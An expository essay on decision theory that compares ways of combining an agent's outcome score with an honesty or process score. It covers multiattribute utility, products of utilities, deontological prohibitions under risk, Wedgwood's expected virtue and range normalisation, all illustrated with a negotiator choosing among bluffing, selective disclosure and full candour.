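*A fungibility theorem*, a post on LessWrong, derives a weighted sum without assuming that the agent satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the agent can randomise among its options, and picks one that can't be improved on any of its values without a loss on another. That choice must maximise some weighted sum of the values with no negative weights. The lottery that Nash's rule picks is an example. With a weight of 1.25 on honesty, A and B tie at 14.5 and C scores 14, so every lottery between A and B maximises the weighted sum.

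But the weights may depend on the available options, as commenters on the post pointed out. Suppose we add a bluff that is certain to get excellent terms and scores 20 and 2. Nash's rule, still with (4, 2) as the disagreement point, now picks an even lottery between C and the new bluff. The matching weight on honesty is 8/3, or about 2.67. With that weight, the agent would have chosen full candour from the original three options. So no single weighted sum describes both choices, although each can be described by its own.

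Whether this counts against Nash's rule or against the weighted sum depends on whether the combined ranking should satisfy independence. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that a social ranking shouldn't satisfy it. If only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But if society is indifferent about who gets it, independence implies that the coin toss is no better. This is a good objection when the utilities belong to people, because a person who was given no chance can complain. It is much weaker for one agent with two scores, because nobody is treated unfairly if the agent never randomises.

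A more serious problem for the weighted sum is that the value of a result may depend on how the agent got it. Harsanyi himself noted in an endnote that people enjoy income differently depending on how easily they earned it.

### When terms and manner interact

In the 1960s and 1970s, decision analysts developed multiattribute utility theory for choices that involve several objectives. An attribute is a scale that measures how far an option achieves one objective. In the negotiator's case, the two attributes are the client's terms and the manner of dealing. A joint utility function U assigns a number to each package of terms and manner, with 0 for poor terms obtained by a bluff and 1 for excellent terms obtained with full candour. Decision analysts studied when U can be split into separate functions for each attribute.

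Peter Fishburn did much of the work on when a utility function splits into a sum. The condition is additive independence, which means the agent cares about the chance of each result and the chance of each manner, but not about which results go with which manners. We can test for it with two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Excellent terms, full candour | Poor terms, bluff |
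| Crossed | Excellent terms, bluff | Poor terms, full candour |

Both lotteries give an even chance of excellent terms and an even chance of full candour, so an agent whose preferences are additively independent is indifferent between them. An agent that values good terms more when it gets them honestly prefers the matched lottery. An agent that mainly wants to avoid failing on both counts prefers the crossed one.

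If the agent is indifferent in every test of this kind, U is a sum. Let x be any terms and y any manner, and let x₀ and y₀ be poor terms and a bluff. Indifference between the matched and crossed lotteries gives

U(x, y) + U(x₀, y₀) = U(x, y₀) + U(x₀, y)

Since U(x₀, y₀) is 0, U(x, y) is the sum of a number that depends only on the terms and a number that depends only on the manner. Harsanyi's Pareto indifference implies additive independence, because the matched and crossed lotteries have the same expected scores on both terms.

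Keeney's *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions* (1971) introduced a weaker condition, utility independence. Terms are utility independent of manner if the agent's preferences among lotteries over terms are the same whichever manner is held fixed. For instance, if the agent, when bluffing, is indifferent between middling terms and a 3/16 chance of excellent terms, it must also be indifferent between them when candid. The two attributes are mutually utility independent if manner is also utility independent of terms. Even then, the agent can prefer the matched lottery to the crossed one.

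Mutual utility independence is enough to determine the form of U. Let u₁ score the terms from 0 (poor) to 1 (excellent), and let u₂ score the manner from 0 (bluff) to 1 (full candour). Let k₁ be the utility of excellent terms obtained by bluffing, and k₂ the utility of poor terms obtained with full candour.

If we fix the terms at poor, U rises from 0 to k₂ as the manner improves. Preferences over manner are the same at every level of terms, so U must be a positive affine transformation of u₂ here:

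U(poor, y) = k₂·u₂(y)

If we fix the terms at excellent, U rises from k₁ to 1, so

U(excellent, y) = k₁ + (1 − k₁)·u₂(y)

For any given manner, U then rises from the first of these values to the second in proportion to u₁, because terms are utility independent of manner:

U(x, y) = U(poor, y) + [U(excellent, y) − U(poor, y)]·u₁(x)

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

U = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁·u₂

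Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls U additive if k₁ + k₂ = 1, because the last term disappears, and multiplicative otherwise. If k₁ + k₂ is less than 1, the last coefficient is positive, and good terms and honest dealing each make the other more valuable. If k₁ + k₂ is more than 1, they partly substitute for each other. The expected utility of the matched lottery minus that of the crossed one is half the last coefficient.

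### Finding the constants

We can find each constant by asking one question about a lottery. For k₁, we ask the agent to compare excellent terms obtained by a bluff with a lottery between the best package and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best package is 60%, k₁ is 0.6. The same question about poor terms obtained with full candour gives k₂. With ten results and ten manners, this method takes 18 answers: eight for each separate function and two for the constants. The unrestricted joint function takes 98.

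Suppose k₁ is 0.6 and k₂ is 0.35, which leaves 0.05 for the last coefficient. Bluffing has an expected u₁ of 1/2 and a u₂ of 0, so its expected utility is 0.3. Selective disclosure has a u₁ of 3/16. Its honesty score of 6 is two thirds of the way from 2 to 8, so its u₂ is 2/3 if the honesty scores form an interval scale. Its expected utility is about 0.352, just above the 0.35 for full candour. Raising k₂ to 0.36 would put full candour first. Keeney recommends varying the constants in this way to see how much the choice depends on them.

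The answers may also show that the formula is wrong for a particular agent. The first of the two agents with joint utility functions described earlier had the same values of 0.6 and 0.35, but gave middling terms obtained by selective disclosure a utility of 0.5. If its u₁ for middling terms is also 3/16, the formula can't produce 0.5, because it gives even middling terms with full candour a utility of only 0.47. The agent satisfies all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but its attributes aren't mutually utility independent.

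Keeney tried the two-attribute method with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital didn't have and the percentage of its blood that went out of date. He checked that her preferences satisfied utility independence, and found that the resulting function represented them reasonably well. He also describes a study by Yntema and Klem in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged how safe it was to land with different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Yntema and Klem fitted a more general formula to each pilot's answers, compared its predictions with the pilot's choices in 40 pairs of situations, and considered the results satisfactory. Both cases suggest that such formulas can approximate an experienced person's judgement, though neither involved a score for the person's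 own conduct.

With more than two attributes, the method also requires that trade-offs between certain pairs of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives procedures for checking the assumptions and applies them to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the standard book on the subject. They circulated it as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* in 1975 and published it in 1976.

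### Keeping the same preferences on a new scale

We can rewrite the formula in terms of the negotiator's original scores by substituting u₁ = (u − 4)/16 and u₂ = (v − 2)/6. With k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = 0.35, multiplying everything by 1,920 and dropping a constant gives

u·v + 70·u + 108·v

If someone changes the outcome scale, we can adjust the coefficients so that the formula still represents the same preferences.

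| Outcome scores | Formula for the same preferences | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | u·v + 70·u + 108·v | 1,080, 1,180, 1,176 |
| Halved | 2·u·v + 140·u + 108·v | 1,080, 1,180, 1,176 |
| Plus 10 | u·v + 70·u + 98·v | 1,780, 1,880, 1,876 |
| Minus 6 | u·v + 70·u + 114·v | 660, 760, 756 |

Halving the outcome scores means doubling the coefficient of every term that includes u. Adding 10 to them increases the product u·v by 10·v, so the coefficient of the term in v alone has to fall by 10. With these adjustments, B stays 100 points ahead of A and 4 points ahead of C.

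The constants k₁ and k₂ also change if we choose different endpoints for the scale. Suppose we set u₁ to 0 at the disaster for the client (original score −10) instead of at poor terms. For the same preferences, k₁ rises from 0.6 to about 0.74 and k₂ falls from 0.35 to about 0.20. The constant k₁ rises because it measures the value of going from the worst terms on the scale to the best, and the scale now covers a wider range of terms. The change does not mean that the agent now cares more about terms and less about honesty.

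### The plain product

The plain product u₁·u₂ is the special case of the formula where k₁ and k₂ are both zero. If k₁ is zero, excellent terms obtained by a bluff are no better than poor terms obtained by a bluff. The plain product therefore implies that there is a level of honesty at which the outcome doesn't matter at all, and also an outcome that makes honesty irrelevant. The first implication is a strong claim about a particular kind of conduct, though someone might accept it on the grounds that a contract obtained by fraud is worthless. Whoever sets the zero of the honesty scale decides which conduct the claim applies to.

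Changing the unit of either score multiplies every product by the same number, so it has no effect on the ranking. Changing the zero does have an effect. If we add c to the outcome score,

(u + c)·v = u·v + c·v

Adding a constant c to the outcome scores adds c times the process score to the original product. Adding 10 to the negotiator's outcome scores therefore gave honesty a separate weight of 10, and full candour ranked first. Subtracting 6 gave honesty an additional weight of −6, and bluffing ranked first. Selective disclosure stays first only if c is between −4.5 and 5. Adding a constant d to the process scores has a similar effect on outcomes, since u·(v + d) = u·v + d·u, where u is the outcome score and v is the process score. When the honesty scale started 10 points higher, the agent had an additional reason to get good terms, and it bluffed.

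The ranking by honesty reverses when outcomes are negative. After subtracting 6, poor terms have a score of −2. Getting them with full candour gives a product of −16, while getting them by a bluff gives −4, so the agent would rather bluff to get the same terms. An agent with this objective would be honest when things were going well and as dishonest as possible when every available outcome was negative. If honesty scores can also be negative, a bad outcome reached dishonestly can have a positive product. An outcome of −10 with an honesty score of −3 gives 30, more than the 24 for bluffing on the original scale.

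Nash's rule avoids these reversals because it considers only options on which neither side falls below the disagreement point. An agent with mutual utility independence avoids them for a different reason: its preferences determine where the zeros of the product should be. The negotiator's formula can be factored as

u·v + 70·u + 108·v = (u + 108)·(v + 70) − 7,560

This agent maximises a product whose factors are zero at an outcome score of −108 and an honesty score of −70, far below the scores of anything it might do. Its k₁ and k₂ determine these zeros. If someone multiplies the raw scores instead, each factor is zero at its scale's arbitrary starting point.

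People who multiply utilities may also want to control how much honesty counts. They can do this by raising v to a power, but not by multiplying it by a weight, which only changes its unit. With u·v², the negotiator's scores are 48, 252 and 256, so full candour ranks first instead of selective disclosure. The ranking still depends on where the zeros are set, but not on the units.

### Products when the manner is uncertain

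In the negotiator's table, each option has a fixed honesty score, so we can multiply it by the expected outcome score. This doesn't work if the agent's conduct depends on how the talks go. The expected value of a product is

E[u·v] = E[u]·E[v] + Cov(u, v)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if high outcome scores tend to go with high process scores and negative if they tend to go with low ones.

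Suppose the talks are equally likely to end in excellent terms (20) or poor terms (4), and the agent is equally likely to end up bluffing (2) or being fully candid (8). The expected scores are 12 and 5, and their product is 60. If the agent is candid whenever the terms are excellent and bluffs whenever they are poor, the product is either 160 or 8, and the expected product is 84. If it gets excellent terms by bluffing and poor terms by being candid, the product is either 40 or 32, and the expected product is 36. Selective disclosure, with a product of 42, ranks between these two policies. Under the plain sum, both policies have an expected total of 17, because the expected sum does not depend on the covariance between the two scores.

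The covariance also explains why Nash's rule led to randomising. Nash's rule multiplies expected gains, which gave 12.8 for the lottery with an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of A. The product of the gains is 12 under B and 0 under A, so the expected product is 9.6. The difference of −3.2 is the covariance, which is negative because the bluff has the better outcome and the worse manner. An agent that maximises the product of expected gains may need to randomise, whereas one that maximises the expected product satisfies independence and never needs to.

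Taking logarithms avoids these complications when there is no uncertainty and both scores are positive, since log(u·v) = log u + log v. A person whose utility is wealth times height, as in the exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, would rank every combination the same way by adding the logarithms of wealth and height. The textbook also describes a more general result, which the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. With three or more attributes, preferences among options whose outcomes are certain have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. This means that when two options have the same values for some attributes, the ranking between them doesn't depend on what those values are. For two attributes, a stronger condition is necessary.

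The textbook also suggests a reason to expect separability. If an agent's preferences aren't separable, the list of attributes may be missing something the agent wants. For example, if the negotiator values good terms more when it gets them honestly, it may also want deserved success. Adding that desire to the list might make the preferences separable. But a score for deserved success depends on both the terms and the manner, so someone still has to judge how the two interact.

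Taking logarithms can change the ranking when the options include lotteries. One bluff has an honesty score of 2 and an even chance of an outcome score of 20 or 4, so its expected product is 24. A second bluff has the same honesty score and a certain outcome score of 10, so its product is 20 and the risky bluff ranks first. If we add expected logarithms instead, the risky bluff ranks second, because it is only as good as a certain outcome score of about 8.9. The outcome scores already reflected the agent's attitude to risk, and taking logarithms made the agent more cautious.

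## 1988 to 2023: economists and philosophers give process its own value

Decision analysts test whether two scores can be added by offering someone pairs of lotteries. Moral philosophers more often compare two cases that differ in only one feature. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that comparing cases this way assumes the features combine by addition.

### Kagan's paired cases

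The best-known pair of cases comes from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Many people find the two men equally bad. Since the cases differ only in whether the man kills the child or lets him die, Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

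Kagan pointed out that this follows only if killing makes the same difference in every case, as it would if each factor added a fixed amount to a total. He gave self-defence as a counterexample. Killing someone is normally much worse than failing to save them, but if they are trying to murder you, pushing them into a pit seems no worse than failing to warn them that they are about to fall in.

Rescaling can't make this pattern additive. If an act's value were a sum, killing would make the act worse in both settings or make no difference in either. Here it makes the act worse in only one, and any rescaling that preserves the ranking also preserves that difference between the settings.

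A single comparison can mislead when the objective is the product of the negotiator's outcome and honesty scores. Raising the honesty score from 2 to 8 adds 72 to the product if the outcome score is 12, but nothing if the outcome score is 0. Someone who looked only at cases with an outcome score of 0 would conclude that honesty doesn't matter.

One reply to Kagan is to describe the factor more narrowly. Perhaps the factor is killing someone who has a right not to be killed, and the attacker has given up that right. The factor is then absent from the self-defence case, and the remaining effects can still be added together. But this only moves the interaction into the factor's description, because we have to know what the person killed was doing before we can say whether the factor is present. Other philosophers, such as Frances Kamm and Jonathan Dancy, accepted that a feature's moral weight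 can change with its context.

In *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, Wedgwood adds up the reasons for and against an act, but allows that a consideration may sometimes give no reason at all. For example, the chance to write a wittier opinion gives a judge no reason to rule for the prosecution. Judith Thomson and Philippa Foot held that justice likewise cancels the reason to help one person when helping would violate another's rights, but Wedgwood thinks justice only outweighs it. This matters for the formula because a large enough benefit could in principle overcome the injustice if the reason to help is outweighed, but not if it is cancelled.

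### Sen on the act of choosing

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of describing what a person chooses. A culmination outcome is the final result alone, while a comprehensive outcome also includes how the choice came about. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but won't rush to take it himself. He ends up in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcomes differ.

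Such a person's preferences may depend on the menu, the set of available options. A polite guest might take an apple from a bowl of two but take nothing if only one is left. This breaks contraction consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists among the axioms behind expected utility. It requires that an option you may choose from a large set is still one you may choose from any smaller set that includes it. A utility function over fruit alone can't represent the guest's choices, but one over comprehensive outcomes can, because taking the last apple is then a different outcome from taking one of two.

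The negotiator's honesty scores could also depend on the menu, so that each tactic is scored relative to the available alternatives. Selective disclosure might deserve a 6 when full candour would badly harm the client, but a 3 when it would do no harm.

### Can manner be part of the outcome?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on the value of its consequences. Philosophers "consequentialise" a rival theory when they restate it as a ranking of suitably detailed outcomes. For example, a theory that forbids killing one innocent person to save several can rank every outcome in which the agent has killed below every outcome in which the agent let people die. This ranking has to be relative to the agent, because one that counted everyone's killings equally would favour killing one person to stop somebody else from killing two.

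The standard objection is that this procedure works for almost any theory, so we learn very little from it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, cites work by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne showing that a very wide range of duties and permissions can be modelled as maximising a specially defined quantity. If we can always find such a quantity after the fact, learning that an agent maximises one doesn't help us predict or guide what it does.

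Nolan also argues that a rational agent can maximise a quantity without that quantity explaining the agent's duties. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to plant a flag on a hill. The soldier wants to follow orders, so planting the flag has the highest expected utility for her, but it has that utility because of the order. A moral duty could shape an agent's utilities in the same way, so that they would reflect what the agent already took its duties to be.

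The philosopher David Lewis, the subject of Nolan's paper, drew a related distinction in two letters of 1991 between pursuing a value, which means trying to have it yourself, and promoting it, which means trying to make the world contain more of it. Someone who promotes honesty rather than pursuing it might tell a lie to make other people more honest. In a combined objective, the process term rewards pursuing a quality, and an outcome term can reward promoting it. Lewis thought both could be described as getting more of something the agent values, and Nolan tentatively concludes that Lewis was an agent-relative consequentialist after all.

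Making manner part of the outcome removes the problem of rescaling, but someone still has to rank the combinations of result and manner. Consequentialising takes this ranking from verdicts we already accept, so it can represent a negotiator that prefers selective disclosure but can't help a designer decide whether the negotiator should prefer it. If the designer scores manner separately from the result, they can work out what to do in new cases, but they need a trade-off weight that changes with the units.

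### Le Menestrel's process utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had left any taste for gambling itself out of their theory. Le Menestrel (2001), in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, uses the choices in Allais's paradox to show that we can't bring it back in by describing the prizes more fully. Suppose we label each prize G if the person won it by gambling. Someone who prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million then satisfies

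0.10·u(G, 5m) + 0.90·u(G, 0) > 0.11·u(G, 1m) + 0.89·u(G, 0)

Subtracting 0.89·u(G, 0) from both sides and adding 0.89·u(G, 1m) gives

0.10·u(G, 5m) + 0.89·u(G, 1m) + 0.01·u(G, 0) > u(G, 1m)

The right-hand side is the utility of a guaranteed million won by gambling. This outcome is impossible, because a guaranteed prize isn't a gamble, but the theory requires a utility for it.

Le Menestrel therefore excludes gambling from the outcomes. Each option has a process and a consequence, which is a set of prizes with their probabilities. The agent has an ordinary expected utility function over consequences and a separate ranking of processes. The main assumption connecting the two is that one option is at least as good overall as another if its process and consequence are both at least as good.

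In the first choice above, both options are gambles, so the person's choice shows which consequence she prefers. Expected utility theory then implies that she also prefers the consequence on the left of the last inequality to a guaranteed million. If she takes the guaranteed million, as many people do, she must dislike gambling, because otherwise the lottery would be at least as good in both respects. Her choices violate expected utility theory when we apply it to everything she cares about, but not when we apply it only to consequences.

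This explanation is testable. If someone who dislikes gambling prefers a guaranteed sum to a lottery, she must also prefer any larger guaranteed sum to that lottery. If she prefers an 11% chance of three million to a 10% chance of five million, she must also prefer three million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of three million and a 1% chance of nothing, because the certain option has the better consequence and involves no gambling. A dislike of gambling also can't explain violations of independence between two options that are both gambles.

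Le Menestrel gives a similar account of a mountaineer described by the economist Jacob Marschak. The mountaineer prefers a 95% chance of survival to both an 80% chance and a 100% chance, which Marschak called irrational. In Le Menestrel's account, the mountaineer wants to survive but also enjoys some danger, so he picks the safer of two dangerous routes and may still turn down a route with no danger.

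This rule gives no guidance whenever outcome and process conflict, as they do for the negotiator. Bluffing gets the best terms but is the least honest, full candour is the most honest but gets the worst terms, and selective disclosure falls between them on both, so none of the three options is at least as good as another in both respects. The rule would exclude only an option like a clumsy half-truth with an outcome score of 6 and an honesty score of 5, which selective disclosure beats on both. Changing the zero or unit of either scale doesn't affect these comparisons, and the honesty scores need only be ordinal.

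If the agent discloses selectively when bluffing would have gotten it better terms, an observer can still infer that it ranks selective disclosure higher as a process, but not how much higher.

### Measuring the influence of process

Le Menestrel also looked for ways to measure the influence of process. In *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001) compare a person making a choice to a balance inside a closed box. If the arms are unequal, a lighter object can outweigh a heavier one. We can still tell whether two objects have the same mass by swapping one for the other on the same side, so each object has a definite mass even though the balance is biased.

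In Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove's example from human choice, a person chooses cleaner air over adding a video recorder to the television, but puts a higher price on the recorder when valuing each separately. On the usual view, these answers can't both reflect the same utilities. They suggest that the utilities are constant and the person treats the two things differently depending on how the choice is set up. They leave open how far we can measure the setup's influence from behaviour alone.

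Le Menestrel and Lemaire (2002), in *Additive Utility with Intransitive Indifference and without Independence*, solved the problem for quantities of a single good. Under their axioms there is a utility function u and a factor α, no greater than 1, such that

x ≻ y exactly when α·u(x) > u(y)

The utility of two amounts together is the sum of their utilities. Suppose α is 0.985 and each euro has a utility of 1. The person is indifferent between €100 and €101, and between €101 and €102, but prefers €102 to €100 because 0.985 × 102 is about 100.5, which is more than 100. She also prefers €2 to €1, even though they differ by one euro, just as €100 and €101 do.

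Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect α, so behaviour determines it uniquely. The zero is fixed here, because utilities have to add up when we combine amounts. If we added 100 to every utility, the formula would no longer rank €102 above €100.

Le Menestrel and Lemaire interpreted α as reflecting concerns about process, but they acknowledged other interpretations. For example, someone who didn't notice small differences would behave the same way. The method also requires a way to combine amounts of the good, and it is hard to see how we could combine two negotiating tactics so that their values add up.

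Surveys can test whether process matters to people when the outcomes are roughly the same. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared Switzerland's 26 cantons, which give citizens different rights to vote directly on laws and spending. They scored each canton's voting rights from 1 to 6 and used a survey in which about 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. People in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied. The effect was larger for citizens than for foreign residents, who live under the same laws but can't vote, and Frey and Stutzer attributed this difference to the value of taking part.

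This is reasonable evidence that people value process, but voters may also choose policies that favour citizens, so the outcomes may differ too. Such data could even yield a trade-off weight, such as the income that would make up for a one-point drop on the voting scale. If the unit of income changed, the estimate would change to match. But the weight would concern how institutions treat people, so we couldn't use it to decide how much honesty an agent should give up for better terms.

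### Prohibitions that nothing outweighs

A designer can avoid choosing a trade-off weight by absolutely prohibiting a type of action, whatever the consequences. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they didn't commit. Philosophers call this structure lexical priority because it resembles dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

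We can represent a prohibition on bluffing by giving each option a pair of numbers. The first number is −1 for a bluff and 0 for anything else, and the second is the outcome score. The negotiator's options become (−1, 12), (0, 7) and (0, 4). The negotiator compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties, so it chooses selective disclosure, (0, 7). It makes the same choice if we halve the outcome scores, add 10 to them, subtract 6 from them, or replace −1 with −1,000.

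But this ranking violates the continuity axiom. The agent prefers selective disclosure to full candour, and full candour to bluffing, so by continuity some lottery between selective disclosure and bluffing should be exactly as good as full candour. But any chance of bluffing, however small, brings the expected first number below 0 and makes the lottery worse than full candour.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why risk is a serious problem for absolute prohibitions. If any chance of violating a prohibition rules out an act, someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise could never do anything, because any action might break a promise he has forgotten. If the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, it will almost never apply. The natural compromise is a threshold, such as a 10% chance, above which no benefit can justify the act.

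The best-known objection to thresholds comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You believe that you should shoot a deliberate killer but must never shoot an innocent person, and you don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

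Suppose each of two skiers has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, and you may shoot only if the chance of hitting an innocent person is below 10%. You may shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. Judging each shot separately would let you shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that hits them both, which is absurd.

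Huemer raises the same difficulty for criminal courts. If each convicted defendant has a 1% chance of being innocent, a court that convicts 500 people has a 99% chance of punishing at least one innocent person. An absolutist who accepts each conviction would apparently have to reject the court.

### How deontologists have replied

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed that deontologists apply the risk threshold to each person separately. Neither skier has more than an 8% chance of being wronged, so you may shoot both, with any number of bullets. But several small risks to the same person can add up to more than the threshold. Huemer also objects that, on this view, it would be better to expose many people to a risk just below the threshold than one person to a risk just above it, even if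 at least one of the many was almost certain to suffer serious harm.

Chad Lee-Stronach kept lexical priority but proposed ignoring very small probabilities. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. One difficulty is that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a violation can become ten separate 1-in-10,000 chances if we describe it in more detail, and each might be small enough to ignore.

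Seth Lazar rejected thresholds, and his *In Dubious Battle* instead treats killing under uncertainty as part of a broader decision theory. Lazar and Lee-Stronach later argued that ordinary finite utilities can represent an absolute prohibition if the outcome term has an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the total value of saving lives can never exceed 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Saving any number of lives could then never justify killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough lives could justify a risk of up to 10% of doing so.

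This proposal satisfies continuity, but it requires a trade-off weight again. The greatest acceptable risk, 10%, is the greatest possible benefit divided by the penalty for a violation. Halving the scores for saving lives while leaving the penalty for killing at 1,000 would lower that risk to 5%.

It also has an odd result for the skiers. Suppose saving ten people is worth 85, saving twenty is worth 95, and an 8% risk of killing an innocent person is worth −80. Shooting one skier is then worth 5 on balance, but shooting both is worth −65. The number of bullets makes no difference, but the view implies that you should save one group and let the other die, because saving the first group already achieves most of the value of saving lives.

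A deontologist may also object to expected utility itself. Suppose someone recklessly endangers another person but by luck does no harm. A deontologist might say that the act still wronged the other person and was worse than a safe one. Orthodox expected utility theory can't reflect this judgment, because it doesn't let the utility of a result depend on how likely the other results were. Le Menestrel encountered the same problem with gambling, since the risk is part of how the person acts.

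### Infinite utilities

In 2010, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele examined whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. They argued that plausible versions of duty-based ethics and virtue ethics fit standard decision theory, while other versions fit less easily. They proposed infinite utilities for absolute duties. According to Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, their rules assign minus infinity to the result of a prohibited act and plus infinity to the result of an obligatory one. They required only that the model give the right verdicts, and didn't claim that someone like Immanuel Kant avoids lying because lies have infinite negative value.

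Multiplying infinity by a positive number or adding a finite number to it gives infinity again, so changing the scale's zero point or unit doesn't affect these utilities. But expected utilities are then not much use for comparing risks. A 1% chance and a 99% chance of minus infinity both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller risk of wrongdoing.

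Tarsney keeps the infinite values but compares options by stochastic dominance instead of taking averages. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In his example, you have tickets for a game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house.

| Option | You promised | You didn't promise |
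|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

Whether painting dominates depends on how likely each option is to reach 20. Painting reaches it only if you promised, and going to the game reaches it only if you didn't, so painting dominates if there is at least a 50% chance that you promised. Below 50%, neither option dominates the other.

This answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, at least in simple cases. The threshold also doesn't depend on the units, because dominance uses only the order of the values, so it would still be 50% if the game were worth 2,000. But the argument requires giving a kept promise the highest possible value. If keeping a promise only meant avoiding a violation, painting would be worth 5 in both columns and would dominate only if you were certain you had promised. It is less clear that an agent achieves something of the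 highest value every time it refrains from bluffing.

### Wedgwood's expected virtue

Wedgwood combines decision theory with virtue ethics by giving finite values to acts. For each virtue, such as justice, beneficence or prudence, he assumes a scale measuring how far an act shows that virtue. An act's score can depend on facts the agent doesn't know. For example, Alice can survive an attack only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield, and she is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack. Killing him is far more unjust if Bill didn't give the order. Wedgwood takes the expected degree of each virtue over the possible states of the world and adds up the results.

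To do this, he first sets a zero for each virtue at the best available act and measures how far the other acts fall short. He calls the shortfall a degree of vice. The expected overall vice of an act A is

OV(A) = Σᵢ Σ_w αᵢ·Vᵢ(A, w)·P(w | A)

Here Vᵢ(A, w) is the degree of vice i that A shows in state w, αᵢ is the weight on that vice, and P(w | A) is the probability of w if the agent does A. The agent has most reason to do the act with the lowest total.

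Wedgwood assumes a 10% chance that Bill is innocent, in which case killing him has an injustice of 10, so the expected vice of killing him is 1. Letting herself die has an imprudence of 10, so Alice has more reason to kill him. This result depends on prudence. If she only tried to minimise expected wrongness, she would have to let herself die however sure she was of Bill's guilt, because doing so is certain not to be wrong.

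Wedgwood assumes that degrees of virtue form an interval scale. He argues that we can compare differences between acts, because we can call the gap in justice between one pair of acts large and the gap between another pair small. This supports some kind of measurement, but such rough comparisons may not determine a scale precisely. They also don't show that we should take averages on that scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, about the strength of reasons, that utility could be any increasing function of an independent measure, depending on the proper attitude to risk. Ellsberg's two notions of utility differed in the same way.

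We can apply the formula to the negotiator by treating good terms as a sign of technical skill, which Aristotle counted among the virtues. The shortfalls in skill are 0, 5 and 8 for A, B and C, and the shortfalls in honesty are 6, 2 and 0. With equal weights of 1, the totals are 6, 7 and 8, so the agent bluffs, as it did under the plain sum. Adding 10 to the outcome scores doesn't change the shortfalls. Halving the outcome scores halves the shortfalls in skill, so the totals become 6, 4.5 and 4, and the agent chooses full candour. Wedgwood's zero therefore keeps the choice the same when a constant is added to the outcome scores, which was already true of sums, and the weights still have to change when the scores' units do.

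This also affects his account of wrongness. Wedgwood thinks people may reasonably weigh the virtues differently, within upper and lower bounds. An act is morally wrong if it is worse in its moral virtues than every act that is best under some reasonable weighting. Suppose honesty is the only relevant moral virtue and its reasonable weights run from 1.3 to 2, with skill weighted at 1. Selective disclosure is best up to a weight of 1.5, and full candour is best above that. Bluffing is less honest than both, so it is wrong, and the other two are permissible.

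If we halve the outcome scores but keep the same bounds, only full candour is ever best, and selective disclosure also becomes wrong. To keep the original verdicts, we would have to halve the bounds too, to 0.65 and 1.

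## 1999 to 2022: putting separate utilities on a common scale

Wedgwood's weights on the virtues, like any trade-off weights, have no meaning until someone fixes the units of the scores. Keeney did this by asking people to compare lotteries. If nobody has answered such questions, a designer can compute the units from the scores themselves, for instance by rescaling them so that the best and worst options are equally far apart on both scales. Such a rule is called a normalisation. Economists devised the best-known normalisations to add up different people's utilities, and philosophers later adapted them for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true.

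### From 0 to 1

Range normalisation gives the worst available option a score of 0 and the best a score of 1:

(u − min u) / (max u − min u)

The negotiator's scores then become:

| Option | Terms | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bluff | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B: disclose selectively | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| C: full candour | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Selective disclosure ranks first, and still does if we halve the outcome scores, add 10 to them, or double the honesty scale. The minimum and maximum change along with the other scores, so any change in the zero point or unit cancels out.

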